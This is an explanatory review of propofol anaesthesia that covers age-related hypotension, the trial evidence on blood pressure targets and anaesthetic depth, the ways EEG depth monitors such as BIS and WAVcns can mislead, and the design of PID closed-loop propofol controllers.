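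Older patients are at greater risk. *The Impact of Age on Propofol Requirement for Inducing Loss of Consciousness* gives two reasons: they are more sensitive to the drug, and it initially spreads through a smaller volume, which makes the same dose more concentrated. A weak heart also makes the drug more concentrated because the dose mixes with less blood as it goes in. In a trial of 235 adults, *Bispectral index to guide induction of anesthesia*, Rüsch, Arndt and colleagues (2018) found that age was by far the strongest predictor of how far blood pressure fell. Aktas Yildirim, Dogan and colleagues (2023), in *Hypotension after Anesthesia Induction*, found that a history of high blood pressure doubled the risk of hypotension, and that patients who developed it had hearts that pumped less blood per beat before induction.

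Dehydrated patients already have less blood stretching their veins, so Zucker and colleagues advise particular caution with them. However, Saugel and colleagues cite trials in which giving patients salt solution before induction did not prevent hypotension, possibly because fasting before surgery leaves most patients less dehydrated than anaesthetists used to assume.

Slower injection may reduce the fall in blood pressure in older patients. *The Influence of Injection Rate on the Hypnotic Effect of Propofol* cites a study in which it did so in patients over 60, and two studies of mainly younger patients in which it made no difference.

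### How much propofol affects pressure, and how much affects depth

In older patients, blood pressure may respond to much lower propofol concentrations than the depth index does. In 12 patients aged 70 to 85 on propofol alone, the EC50 for depth was above 7 mg/l, but the EC50 for blood pressure was only about 2 mg/l, according to Yousefi and colleagues.

In the original 1999 study, Kazama and colleagues compared the effects of propofol on systolic pressure and the BIS in four age groups. They also found that pressure responds more slowly than the BIS, especially in the elderly, so an older patient's pressure may still be falling after the BIS has settled at its target.

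With a steepness of 2, as in the earlier example, the Hill equation gives half of the maximal fall in blood pressure at 2 mg/l and 92% of it at 7 mg/l. If an older patient really needed 7 mg/l for adequate anaesthesia, their pressure would fall by nearly as much as propofol can make it fall, though not to zero. The effects on pressure and on the brain are measured on different scales, and half the maximal effect on pressure is not as severe as half the maximal effect on the brain.

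However, few patients have surgery on propofol alone. Adding an opioid lowers the propofol concentration they need because it weakens the painful signals that would otherwise rouse them. Concentrations of 2 or 3 mg/l are typical of the Swiss records described earlier, and the same calculation gives 50% of the maximal fall at 2 mg/l and 69% at 3 mg/l.

Opioids thus narrow the gap between the two concentrations, but they also lower blood pressure. In the records of 25,000 patients, hypotension was more common when staff gave propofol with an opioid. Garraza-Obaldia and colleagues found that the opioid remifentanil slows the heart, which lowers blood pressure, but found no sign that it strengthens propofol's effect on pressure. They simulated three combinations of the two drugs, each strong enough to stop about 70% of patients from responding to a painful stimulus. All three carried a significant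 risk of hypotension, so replacing some of the propofol with remifentanil did not eliminate that risk.

Other estimates of sensitivity differ greatly from Kazama and colleagues' figures. *The influence of age on propofol pharmacodynamics* reports measurements of loss of consciousness in volunteers.

| Study | People | Effect | Concentration for half the effect (mg/l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazama and colleagues | Patients aged 70 to 85 | Lower blood pressure | about 2 |
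| Kazama and colleagues | Patients aged 70 to 85 | Lower depth index | above 7 |
| *The influence of age* | Volunteers aged 75 | Loss of consciousness | 1.25 |
| *The influence of age* | Volunteers aged 25 | Loss of consciousness | 2.35 |
| Garraza-Obaldia and colleagues | Women having gynaecological procedures | Lower blood pressure | 8.79 |

Yousefi and colleagues say that propofol's effect on depth of anesthesia varies little with age, but among the volunteers, the 75-year-olds lost consciousness at about half the concentration that the 25-year-olds needed. Losing consciousness takes far less propofol than reaching an index in the surgical range, which explains part of the difference between 1.25 and 7.

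For blood pressure, the two estimates differ more than fourfold. The women were healthier and probably much younger, and Garraza-Obaldia and colleagues fitted a different curve to different measurements. The ratio of 2 to 7 therefore can't serve as a safety margin for any particular patient. Several kinds of study have found that older patients' pressure falls further at the same dose, so that finding is much better established.

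### Can a more careful induction prevent the fall?

If hypotension came mostly from overdosing individual patients, a brain monitor should help prevent it by showing when a patient had received enough. Rüsch and colleagues tested this at a German hospital in patients with a median age of 48 who were having minor surgery. One group received 2 mg/kg of propofol. In the other, the anaesthetist adjusted the dose to bring the monitor's reading (BIS) to between 40 and 60.

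MAP fell below 60 mmHg in 44% of patients with BIS guidance and 45% of those without. The median largest fall was also similar, at 33 mmHg with guidance and 30 mmHg without. Guidance hardly changed the typical dose, which was 1.93 mg/kg with it and 2 mg/kg without, so the trial does not show whether a lower dose would have protected patients.

In the trial's supplementary table, *Correlations between BIS and MAP and ΔMAP*, the correlation between BIS and mean arterial pressure (MAP) never exceeded 0.245 over the first eight minutes, so BIS accounted for at most 6% of the variation in pressure. An automated controller that reads only BIS therefore has almost no information about a patient's blood pressure during induction.

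Aktas Yildirim and colleagues compared TCI with manual injection in 200 patients about to have major abdominal surgery in Istanbul. Anaesthetists used the BIS in both groups. In the TCI group, they started with an effect-site target of 3 mg/l and changed it in steps of 0.5 mg/l. MAP fell below 65 mmHg within ten minutes in 13% of the TCI group and 34% of the manual group. The median doses were almost the same, at 155 and 150 mg.

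Aktas Yildirim and colleagues say that TCI delivered the drug more slowly than manual injection, which would be the obvious explanation for the result. But the induction times they report are the other way round, with 47 seconds for TCI and 150 for manual injection. The numbers are probably swapped. If they aren't, speed cannot explain the result. The anaesthetists also knew which method they were using, and the trial took place at a single hospital.

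Aktas Yildirim and colleagues suggest that a slow manual infusion might do just as well as TCI. They also cite a Cochrane review that found no difference in adverse events between computer-controlled and manual propofol, though its trials used a mixture of models and patients. The two induction trials are compatible if the speed of the dose matters more than its size. In that case a closed-loop system could protect patients by inducing them gently, at the cost of a longer wait for unconsciousness. (A later section covers controllers that limit the fall in blood pressure directly.)

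### Does low blood pressure injure organs?

Hypotension has no agreed definition. The most common threshold is a MAP of 65, but Rüsch and colleagues used 60, and others use systolic pressure or a percentage fall from the patient's normal level. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a MAP below 65 or 20% below baseline. The median baseline in that study was about 87, so a typical patient would count as hypotensive at about 70, before reaching 65.

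The choice greatly affects how common the problem looks. Adiyeke and colleagues analysed 50,021 major operations at a Florida hospital and found hypotension in 70% of the earlier ones and 61% of the later ones. Hypotension this common cannot be catastrophic for every patient who has it, so researchers also look at how low the pressure falls and for how long.

Many observational studies link lower blood pressure to worse outcomes. In 2013 Walsh and colleagues analysed about 33,000 operations in Cleveland. Even one to five minutes with a MAP below 55 was associated with 18% higher odds of kidney injury and 30% higher odds of heart muscle injury, and the odds rose with longer exposure. Saugel and colleagues put the threshold for harm at a MAP of about 65 and list death among the outcomes associated with hypotension. *Pre-induction nociception indices are associated with post-induction hypotension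 during general anesthesia* also lists stroke as an associated outcome.

In the Florida records, kidney injury followed 12% of operations with hypotension and 10% of those without. This raw comparison does not account for how ill the patients were. Frail patients and those who bleed heavily have lower pressures, and they would suffer more kidney injury even if low pressure itself did no harm. Statistical adjustment for the recorded differences between patients removes only some of this bias.

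Randomised trials can separate the two explanations, and most have found no benefit from keeping blood pressure higher. The main exception is INPRESS (Futier and colleagues, 2017), which randomised 298 high-risk patients in France to two groups. The first group had their systolic pressure kept within 10% of its normal value. The second was treated only when systolic pressure fell below 80 mmHg or more than 40% below normal. Inflammation combined with organ failure occurred in 38% of the first group and 52% of the second.

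POISE-3, reported by Marcucci and colleagues in 2023, was far larger, with 7,490 patients. Clinical teams aimed for a MAP of at least 80 in one group and at least 60 in the other during surgery. The groups also differed in how patients took their blood pressure tablets around the operation. Major vascular complications occurred in 13.9% of patients in the higher-target group and 14.0% in the lower-target group.

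Two trials from 2025 tested blood pressure targets tailored to the patient. In IMPROVE-multi, Saugel and colleagues randomised 1,142 high-risk patients having major abdominal surgery in Germany. The target was the patient's own average night-time MAP, measured before the operation, in one group and the usual 65 or above in the other. Within a week, 33.5% of the tailored group and 30.5% of the other group had a kidney injury, heart injury or cardiac arrest, or died. The tailored group did slightly worse, but the difference is well within chance. The Dutch PRETREAT trial set targets of 70, 80 or 90 according to each patient's predicted risk of hypotension. It stopped early, after about 3,200 patients, because the strategy was not reducing disability six months later.

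These trials make it unlikely that a MAP of 65 to 80 does substantial harm to most patients, but they provide much less evidence about lower pressures. Leaving patients at a MAP of 50 would be unethical, so the comparison groups also received treatment. INPRESS allowed the lowest pressures in its comparison group and found the clearest benefit, which is consistent with a threshold for harm somewhere below the usual targets. But it was also the smallest of the four trials, and small trials more often produce large effects by chance.

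The trials also mostly used vasopressors to raise blood pressure. These drugs constrict blood vessels, which raises the pressure but does not always increase blood flow to the organs. None of the four trials tested whether giving less propofol prevents harm. A controller that avoids an overdose might do more good than a vasopressor that treats its effects, but this remains a hypothesis.

### Is deep anaesthesia harmful in itself?

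At high doses of propofol or an inhaled anaesthetic, the EEG alternates between bursts of activity and flat stretches, a pattern called burst suppression. Observational studies have found more deaths and more delirium (acute confusion) in patients with deep anaesthesia or long periods of suppression. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a frail brain reaches a lower EEG index at the same dose.

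In the largest trial, Balanced (2019), Short and colleagues randomised 6,644 patients to a BIS target of 50 or 35. The patients were aged 60 or over, had significant other illness, and were having operations expected to last at least two hours. Before randomisation, the anaesthetist chose a suitable blood pressure range for each patient. This helped to separate the effect of depth of anaesthesia from that of low blood pressure, and the groups' average MAP differed by only about 3.5 mmHg.

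After a year, 6.5% of the lighter group and 7.2% of the deeper group had died. The hazard ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.07, so the data are consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or a slight harm from lighter anaesthesia. The median BIS was 47 in the lighter group and 39 in the deeper group, a gap of 8 points instead of the planned 15. Balanced rules out a large effect on death for a difference of this size, but it provides little evidence about patients who spend hours in burst suppression.

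The results on delirium are mixed. Among 655 of the Balanced patients, Evered and colleagues found delirium in 19% of those with a target of 50 and 28% of those with a target of 35. A year later, 9% of the first group and 20% of the second had a measurable decline in thinking or memory.

ENGAGES (Wildes et al., 2019) did not find such a benefit. It included 1,232 patients aged 60 or over having major surgery at a hospital in St Louis. In one group, anaesthetists watched the EEG and reduced the dose to limit suppression. The median duration of suppression was 7 minutes in this group and 13 minutes in the usual-care group. Delirium occurred in 26% of the EEG-guided group and 23% of the usual-care group. Fewer patients in the EEG-guided group died within 30 days (4 compared with 19), but death was not the main outcome and the numbers are small.

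Deschamps and colleagues repeated the design in ENGAGES-Canada (2024), with 1,140 patients having heart surgery at four hospitals. EEG guidance again reduced both the dose and the time in suppression. Delirium occurred in 18% of each group, and deaths at 30 days did not clearly differ.

The results may conflict because the trials compared different depths of anaesthesia. In Balanced, half of the anaesthetists deliberately aimed for deep anaesthesia. In the two ENGAGES trials, the comparison group received ordinary care, which was already lighter than that for many patients. Deliberately deep anaesthesia could cause delirium even if making ordinary anaesthesia slightly lighter does not prevent it. The Balanced result could also be due to chance, since it came from a tenth of the trial's patients.

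All of these trials relied mainly on inhaled anaesthetics, so applying their results to propofol involves some guesswork. Still, they give a rough idea of how much a controller's target matters. CONCERT-CL, the Chinese machine described earlier, kept patients at a typical index of about 47, close to that of the lighter group in Balanced. Nothing in the trials suggests danger at that level. But a patient who averages 47 may spend long spells at 30, and the trials are much less reassuring about those.

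## When does the brain monitor mislead the controller?

A closed-loop system adjusts propofol to keep the depth index at its target, so when the index is wrong, the display still shows the target and hides the error. Suppose the target is 50 and the monitor reads 15 points too low for a particular patient. The controller cuts the propofol until the display shows 50, which leaves the patient at a true level of 65. If the monitor reads 15 points too high, the controller gives more propofol until the display shows 50, which leaves the patient at a true level of 35.

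When the monitor reads falsely low, the controller withholds propofol from a patient who may be awake. A falsely high reading leads it to give an overdose, which lowers blood pressure.

### How a monitor turns the EEG into a number

As the propofol concentration rises, the EEG changes in a fairly regular order, which the Royal College of Anaesthetists describes in its audit report. Fast activity increases first, then slower waves take over and grow larger and more regular. At high doses, burst suppression begins, and finally the signal goes flat. A depth monitor measures how much of each kind of activity the recent EEG contains and combines these measurements into one number. The BIS uses the last 60 seconds of EEG, according to *Processed EEG for personalized dosing of anesthetics during general anesthesia*.

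Because the BIS formula is proprietary, researchers have had to reverse-engineer it. Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*, used records from 5,427 patients to model it as five ranges, each with its own linear formula. Connor (2022), in *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*, worked from the program itself, which an earlier project had extracted from an A-2000 monitor. Connor ran the program on EEG recordings from 12 surgical patients, traced what it did, and rewrote it in readable form. The rewritten version's results had a correlation of 0.997 with the original's.

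The index depends mostly on the low-gamma band, fast activity above about 30 cycles per second. It apparently doesn't use bispectral analysis, the technique it is named after. Newer monitors may work differently, but Liu and colleagues used one from the same A-2000 series in the CONCERT-CL trial.

Some experimental controllers use the NeuroSENSE monitor, which computes a different index called the WAVcns. This index also relies on the gamma band, but it is calculated by comparing each second of EEG with two references, a normal waking EEG and a flat one. Its value shows which reference that second resembles more, on a scale designed to match the BIS.

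NeuroWave Systems, the manufacturer, developed the WAVcns with closed-loop systems in mind and says it has fully disclosed the algorithm. It describes the index as delay-free, linear and time-invariant. The last two terms mean that a given change in measured brain activity moves the index by the same amount at any depth and at any time. A controller is much easier to design for such an index than for one whose formula changes from range to range. The monitor still smooths the index before displaying it, over a window that by default varies between 5 and 60 seconds.

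### When the reading is too low

Forehead muscles produce electrical activity that overlaps the gamma band, so some of the signal measured as fast brain activity may come from muscle. A muscle relaxant removes the muscle signal without making the patient less conscious.

In a 2003 study by Messner and colleagues, three of the researchers took suxamethonium, a short-acting muscle relaxant, without any anaesthetic. Their BIS fell from 96 or 97 to lows between 9 and 64. The monitor was an early version, so Schuller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with ten volunteers and two versions then in use. They tested both suxamethonium and rocuronium, a longer-acting relaxant, and the volunteers communicated by moving an isolated forearm.

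The index fell immediately to about 80, then dropped sharply again several minutes later. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, a review of these experiments, reports that it reached a median of 66 with suxamethonium and 73 with rocuronium. The lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, and some volunteers stayed below 60 for several minutes. The raw EEG did not change, except that the traces of muscle and eye movement disappeared. The index returned to normal only after the volunteers could move again.

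The monitor reads about 97 for an awake person who has had no muscle relaxant, 47 points above a target of 50. If it reads 66 for the same person, the error is only 16 points, so a controller that corrects in proportion to the error would increase the propofol by about a third as much. At a reading of 44, the controller would reduce the infusion even though the patient is fully awake.

Other monitors have the same fault. In *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023) replayed the volunteers' EEG recordings to the Entropy monitor. Its main index fell below 60 in 17 of 19 tests, though replaying the same recording 30 times did not always give the same results. In *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025) did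 the same with the Conox monitor, and 42% of its readings during paralysis were below 60. These results all seem to come from the same ten people, but the three monitors process the EEG in quite different ways.

*Paralyzed while awake* also gives reasons to doubt that the problem is serious in practice. Connor's reconstruction contains no step that deliberately measures muscle activity. Trials that allowed relaxants still found less awareness with BIS monitoring. Two other studies gave the relaxant mivacurium to people under propofol with a BIS between 40 and 50 and found little change.

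However, those people were already unconscious and probably had little muscle activity left to lose, so the mivacurium studies can't show what happens when a paralysed patient wakes. A formula can also pick up muscle activity without being designed to. The awareness trials are more reassuring, and they are consistent with the volunteers' median readings of 66 and 73. Those readings would still prompt an anaesthetist or a controller to give more propofol, though less than the patient needs.

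Pain can also lower the index instead of raising it, because in some patients a painful stimulus produces large slow waves rather than fast activity. A controller would then reduce the propofol just as the surgery became more stimulating.

A few healthy people have an inherited low-voltage EEG. Schnider and colleagues reported in 1998 that one such volunteer had implausibly low BIS readings. A controller would give such a patient too little propofol from the start. This is hard to recognise during an operation, because a patient who is unusually sensitive to propofol also has a low index.

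In *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*, van Heusden, West and colleagues describe a patient whose WAVcns index stayed below 40 even after the controller had cut the propofol to the lowest concentration it allowed. They attribute this to slow clearance of the drug, and the team lowered that minimum. After 70 minutes the index rose in response to surgery, which suggests that it had been working all along.

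*Applications and Limitations of Neuro-Monitoring in Paediatric Anaesthesia and Intravenous Anaesthesia* lists poor blood flow to the brain, low blood pressure and low body temperature among the conditions that affect the BIS. If one of these lowers the BIS, giving less propofol may well be the right response. But the controller could also remove a warning sign of the underlying emergency by bringing the BIS back to 50.

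### When the reading is too high

Suxamethonium makes muscles twitch before it paralyses them. In *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index*, the average BIS of anaesthetised patients rose from 48.5 before the injection to 69.3 just after the twitching, although none of them was awake. A controller would respond by giving more propofol around the time of intubation, when many patients' blood pressure is already falling.

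The index may also change near the end of surgery, when the anaesthetist reverses the relaxant. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of neuromuscular blockade reversal on bispectral index and frontal electromyogram*, give two possible reasons for a rise. The forehead muscles may become active again, or the muscles may resume sending signals to the brain, which would rouse the patient. If the surgeon has not finished, only the second calls for more propofol, but the controller cannot distinguish the two from the index alone.

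The Royal College names ketamine, nitrous oxide and xenon among the anaesthetics that do not produce the usual EEG pattern. Ketamine can raise the BIS while it deepens the anaesthesia, so a controller would give more propofol to a patient who now needs less. Nitrous oxide has a considerable anaesthetic effect but hardly changes the EEG. If an anaesthetist added it, the controller would not reduce the propofol in response, and the patient would receive more than necessary.

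The WAVcns may be less sensitive to ketamine. In *The Effect of Ketamine and Rocuronium on the Neurosense WAVcns Index*, Vereecke, Agrawal and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 41 patients already under steady propofol and remifentanil. The index rose after ketamine, but not significantly more than in patients who received no extra drug. Each of the four groups had only about ten patients, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Two of the authors worked for the manufacturer. Rocuronium did lower the index, so the WAVcns may share the BIS's problem with relaxants.

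Age causes a more lasting error. *The effect of age on electroencephalogram measures of anesthesia hypnosis* reports that patients over 65 lost consciousness at BIS values about 18 points higher than younger patients. The study covered only induction, but if the same difference persisted during surgery, an older patient kept at a target of 50 would be as deeply anesthetized as a younger patient at 32.

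There is some evidence that this leads to overdosing. In *Age influences on Propofol estimated brain concentration and entropy during maintenance*, anaesthetists adjusted propofol to keep the Entropy index between 40 and 60. Older patients woke at lower propofol concentrations than younger ones, so one would expect them to need less during surgery too, but they received about the same.

*Impact of age on the reliability of GE Entropy™ module indices* found that patients on inhaled anaesthetics, especially older ones, could have burst suppression even with an index in the recommended range. An automated controller would wrongly accept such readings more consistently than an anaesthetist, who may aim for a lighter reading in an older patient. The error would especially affect older patients, whose blood pressure also falls furthest.

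### When the reading is late or missing

The BIS manufacturer gives a processing delay of 5 to 10 seconds, but researchers have measured longer ones. In *Time delay of index calculation*, Pilge, Zanner and colleagues (2006) fed artificial EEG signals to three monitors, switched the signals suddenly from one state to another, and timed how long each index took to settle. In *Time delay of electroencephalogram index calculation*, Zanner, Pilge and colleagues (2009) repeated the test with EEG recorded around surgery. In *Evaluation of Bispectral Index time delay in response to anesthesia induction*, Ferreira, Mendes and colleagues (2019) compared the BIS of 45 patients with a PK/PD model's predictions, so their estimate includes any error in the model. *Time delay of the qCON monitor and its performance during state transitions* reports shorter delays for the main index of the Conox monitor.

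| Monitor | Test | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, Narcotrend and Cerebral State Index | Artificial EEG (Pilge and colleagues) | 14 to 155 |
| BIS, Narcotrend and Cerebral State Index | Recorded EEG (Zanner and colleagues) | 24 to 122 |
| BIS | Comparison with a drug model (Ferreira and colleagues) | 30 on average |
| Conox (qCON) | Change from awake or sedated to anaesthetised | 21 |
| Conox (qCON) | Change from anaesthetised to awake or sedated | 26 |

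During induction, a delay in the index leads the system to give too much propofol. At the package insert's rate of 40 mg every ten seconds, a patient would receive another 120 mg, most of a full induction dose, in the 30 seconds before the index caught up. A closed-loop system therefore has to induce more slowly than this or stop before the index reaches its target.

During maintenance, the greater concern is a patient who starts to wake. The controller keeps giving the old dose until the index rises, and the extra propofol then takes minutes to work. The delays in the first two tests also varied with the starting and final values and the direction of change. Engineers can design for a delay of known length, but a variable delay requires a more cautious controller.

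Surgeons often cut and seal tissue with electrocautery, an electric current that can swamp the tiny voltages of the EEG and leave the monitor with no reading. A missing reading is easier to notice than a wrong one, which may look normal. In a typical case that Van Heusden and colleagues show from a series of 45 operations, electrocautery cut off the feedback when the procedure began, 14 minutes into the recording. At 27 minutes the propofol syringe was empty, so for a short time the controller could not deliver the drug either. The researchers expect a temporary failure of this kind in most operations.

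### How well do indices detect a responsive patient?

The monitor's measured accuracy depends on how hard the test is. In 75 Canadian patients, researchers compared WAVcns readings taken before any propofol with readings taken just before intubation. The readings distinguished the two states almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 99.5%, where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. But the two states are very different, and the patients had not yet received a muscle relaxant. The best cut-off between the states was 83, far above the usual surgical range.

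*Detection of awareness in surgical patients with EEG-based indices* (2003) describes a harder test. Researchers asked 40 patients to squeeze a hand every 30 seconds, using the isolated forearm technique during paralysis, and compared readings from before and after a patient stopped or resumed responding. The BIS put a responsive and an unresponsive reading in the right order only 68% of the time, and the patient state index, from a rival monitor, did so 69% of the time. Processing delay probably explains part of the poor result, because the index may not settle within 30 seconds, but a controller has to act on the same late readings.

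*The ability of bispectral index to detect intra‐operative wakefulness during total intravenous anaesthesia* (Russell, 2013) tested the BIS during surgery. While the anaesthetist aimed for a BIS of 55 to 60, 16 women responded to commands a total of 80 times by moving a hand, and the BIS detected 47 of those responses. It also suggested consciousness 220 times when no hand moved, so only 18% of its warnings coincided with a response. None of the women recalled the surgery, though two vaguely remembered squeezing fingers.

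A controller acting on these readings would have missed 33 responses and given extra propofol 220 times when there was no response. Some of that extra propofol might have been useful, since a patient who does not respond may still be lightly anaesthetised.

Russell also found that the median BIS was 61 when patients responded during surgery and 75 when they opened their eyes afterwards, at almost the same estimated propofol concentration. The patients may have been more awake after surgery, but the muscle relaxant they received for the operation could also have lowered the earlier reading if the index depends partly on muscle activity.

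### What can the system do about a bad signal?

The simplest defence is to reject poor data. The BIS monitor displays a signal quality score from 0 to 100 and a separate bar for muscle activity, and the NeuroSENSE stops reporting an index when signal quality falls below 50%. These checks work well against interference from electrocautery but leave more gaps in the feedback. They offer little protection against errors caused by muscle relaxants, because a paralysed patient's signal is unusually clean. Averaging, as in CONCERT-CL, also helps with brief disturbances but slows the response.

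When the signal disappears, CONCERT-CL can keep its target concentration constant while the TCI pump continues to taper the infusion. Holding the infusion rate constant would be less safe, because if the signal failed during induction, the pump would keep infusing at a very high rate. Either way, the dose no longer responds to the patient's condition, and signal loss from electrocautery often coincides with surgery that increases the patient's need for propofol.

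A PK/PD model could instead estimate the missing index and let the controller carry on. Van Heusden and colleagues cite a proposal of this kind by Tao and colleagues. However, even the Eleveld model is often far off for individual patients, so the estimate soon becomes unreliable unless the system has fitted the model to the patient beforehand. (The next section covers limits on the predicted concentration, which also work without a signal.)

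A second signal helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. Adding an Entropy monitor to a BIS monitor would do little to correct errors caused by muscle relaxants, because forehead muscle activity affects both readings. Heart rate and blood pressure do not depend on the forehead muscles, but they often stay normal in a patient who is awake.

A nerve stimulator, which measures how paralysed the patient is, may be a more useful addition. CONCERT-CL already had one in the trial, where it also controlled the rocuronium infusion and kept patients partly paralysed for most of the operation. A low BIS is less trustworthy in partly paralysed patients, so a controller could use the stimulator's reading to limit how far it reduces the propofol. But patients whose low BIS is correct would then be anaesthetised more deeply than necessary.

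Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, explored a more direct approach by looking for the brain activity that accompanies an attempt to move in awake, paralysed volunteers. This was a proof of principle in volunteers who had received no anaesthetic and were trying to cooperate. A drowsy patient might be aware without trying to move, so the absence of the signal would not prove unconsciousness.

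The last resort is to return control to the anaesthetist, as CONCERT-CL allowed at any time. The anaesthetist can look at the raw EEG, check the line and ask what the surgeon is doing. But a system that handed over whenever the surgeon used electrocautery would interrupt most operations repeatedly, and staff might start to ignore it. If handovers were rare, the anaesthetist would not have been adjusting the propofol and would have to catch up quickly.

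### Would a different EEG measure help?

Researchers have proposed several replacements, mostly to deal with age or delay. One of them, permutation entropy, measures how irregular the order of rises and falls in the EEG is. In *The effect of age*, it was the only one of four measures that did not differ significantly between age groups. The BIS and Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how hard the signal is to compress, were higher in older patients, and their alpha waves were weaker. *Permutation entropy is not an age-independent parameter for EEG-based anesthesia monitoring* disputes the result for permutation entropy. The outcome may depend on calculation settings, such as how many consecutive points are compared. An index that adjusted for age might be a simpler solution, since current ones apply the same formula to every adult.

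*A novel spectral entropy-based index for assessing the depth of anaesthesia* reports an index that detected the change from deep to moderate anaesthesia in 14 patients an average of 158 seconds before the BIS did. This lead may not reflect a faster response. Both indices had to cross the same threshold of 35, so if the new index tends to read a few points higher, it will cross first even if it responds no faster. The comparison also had no independent evidence of when the patients' state changed.

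Machine-learning models that estimate depth of anaesthesia from recorded operations can now reach correlations above 0.8 with the reference index. If that index is the BIS, a model that copies it perfectly will also copy its errors in older patients and in patients given muscle relaxants. Looking at the EEG directly has limits too. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues found in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia* that patients could respond to commands while their EEG showed alpha and delta waves over the forehead, a pattern that anaesthetists associate with unconsciousness under propofol.

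Schuller and colleagues' recordings would be a useful first test for any new index because every participant was awake. Developers could replay them through the index, as the researchers did with Entropy and Conox, without paralysing anyone again. An index that read below 60 on those recordings would be unsafe as the only signal for a controller in paralysed patients, even if it agreed well with the BIS.

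## How does a PID controller dose, and what do its safety bounds do?

A PID controller sets the infusion rate from the current error in the depth index, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. It needs no PK/PD model of the patient. Much of the published detail on PID control of propofol comes from a group at the University of British Columbia, which built its controllers around the WAVcns index. The group also limits the dose with safety bounds, which keep the propofol concentration predicted by a PK/PD model within a fixed range, regardless of the index value.

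### What the three terms do

Every five seconds, the controller recalculates the rate from this formula:

rate = K × (e + A / Ti + Td × s)

The error e is the index minus its target, so it is positive when the patient is too lightly anaesthetised. A is the error added up over time, and s is the index's rate of change. Tuning the controller means choosing the constants K, Ti and Td, which this section calls its gains.

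van Heusden, Dumont and colleagues (2014), in *Design and clinical evaluation of robust PID control of propofol anesthesia*, give the gains of a controller for children aged 6 to 17. K is 0.066 ml/h of 1% propofol per index point for each kilogram of body weight, Ti is 180 seconds and Td is 60 seconds. For a child of 50 kg, each point of error is therefore worth 3.3 ml/h, or 33 mg an hour.

Suppose this child is awake with an index of 90, and the target is 50. The error of 40 points makes the proportional term 132 ml/h. The integral term starts at zero and grows by 44 ml/h every minute while the error stays at 40. If the index has not moved after three minutes, the integral term has also reached 132 ml/h, and the pump runs at 264 ml/h. By then the child has received about 2.5 mg/kg, including a fixed starting dose of 25 mg. This is roughly the average dose at which the children's index fell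 below 60 in the trial.

The derivative term lowers the infusion rate while the index is falling. At a fall of 20 points a minute, it subtracts 66 ml/h. When the index reaches 70, the proportional term has shrunk to 66 ml/h, so the two cancel and only the integral term is left. In practice the derivative term responds slightly late, because the system first smooths the index to remove noise.

Once the index has settled at the target of 50, the proportional and derivative terms are zero and the integral term supplies the whole infusion, say 60 ml/h. A controller with just a proportional term could deliver 60 ml/h only while the index stayed 18 points above the target.

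When the surgeon cuts, the index rises from 50 to 60 in half a minute. During the rise, the derivative term adds 66 ml/h. This extra dose stops as soon as the index levels off, leaving 33 ml/h from the proportional term. If the index stays at 60, the integral term adds another 11 ml/h every minute. When the surgeon pauses, the patient needs less propofol and the integral term is too high, but it starts to fall only after the index drops below the target.

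### Overshoot and windup

The Hill curve is nearly flat at low concentrations, so during induction the index hardly changes while propofol builds up in the brain, and the integral term keeps growing. Soltesz, Hahn and colleagues point out in *Individualized PID Control of Depth of Anesthesia Based on Patient Model Identification* that the index then drops too far, and the only way to correct the overshoot is to wait.

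One remedy is to lower the target gradually instead of setting it to 50 at once. *Constrained Control of Depth of Hypnosis During Induction Phase* (Hosseinzadeh, Dumont and Garone, 2018) describes a filter that does this with a time constant of about two minutes. The filter reduces the overshoot but doesn't rule out an overdose. A filter slow enough to protect every patient would make induction very slow.

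A separate problem, integral windup, arises when the pump cannot deliver the rate that the formula produces. Suppose the same child has overshot to an index of 35. The proportional term is about −50 ml/h and the integral term is +50 ml/h, so the pump has just stopped. If the index stays at 35 for ten minutes, the integral term keeps falling by 16.5 ml/h each minute and reaches −115 ml/h, even though the pump cannot go below zero.

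Surgery then raises the index to 60. The proportional term becomes +33 ml/h, but the total is still −82 ml/h, so the pump stays off. Ignoring the derivative term, the index would have to stay at 60 for seven and a half minutes before the pump restarted, and a child who may be waking up would receive no propofol during that time.

The usual cure is back-calculation. The software compares the rate from the formula with the rate the pump can deliver, and uses the difference to correct the integral term:

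extra change in the integral term = (delivered rate − calculated rate) / Tt

The adult version of the controller uses a Tt of 60 seconds. With this correction, the calculated rate in the example settles at −16.5 ml/h instead of sinking to −165 ml/h. When the index rises to 60, the pump starts immediately at 66 ml/h. The children's controller used a simpler method, freezing the integral term whenever the pump was at a limit. *Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning* clamps the integral term of its comparison PID controller.

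None of these methods prevents the overshoot at induction, because the pump is usually not at a limit while the integral term builds up.

### One set of gains for everyone

Gains that suit one patient may make another patient's index oscillate. If a patient is very sensitive or responds late, each correction turns out to be too large, and the controller has to correct in the other direction. Soltesz (2013), in *On Automation in Anesthesia*, cites two earlier clinical studies in which this happened in some patients.

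Robust tuning is meant to prevent oscillations that don't die away. Engineers calculate two margins for each patient in a simulated set. The gain margin is the factor by which the patient's response to propofol could increase before oscillations persisted, and the delay margin is how much extra delay the loop could tolerate before the same happened. The controller's gains must leave large enough margins even for the patient with the smallest ones.

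For the first version of the children's controller, van Heusden and colleagues used 14 virtual patients, and the smallest gain margin was 4.0. After 23 operations, they added 14 more virtual patients identified from the new recordings, and the smallest margin fell to 2.1 with the same controller gains. The first set had missed some difficult patients. A margin calculated from a set of virtual patients does not show how stable the controller will be for a patient unlike any of them.

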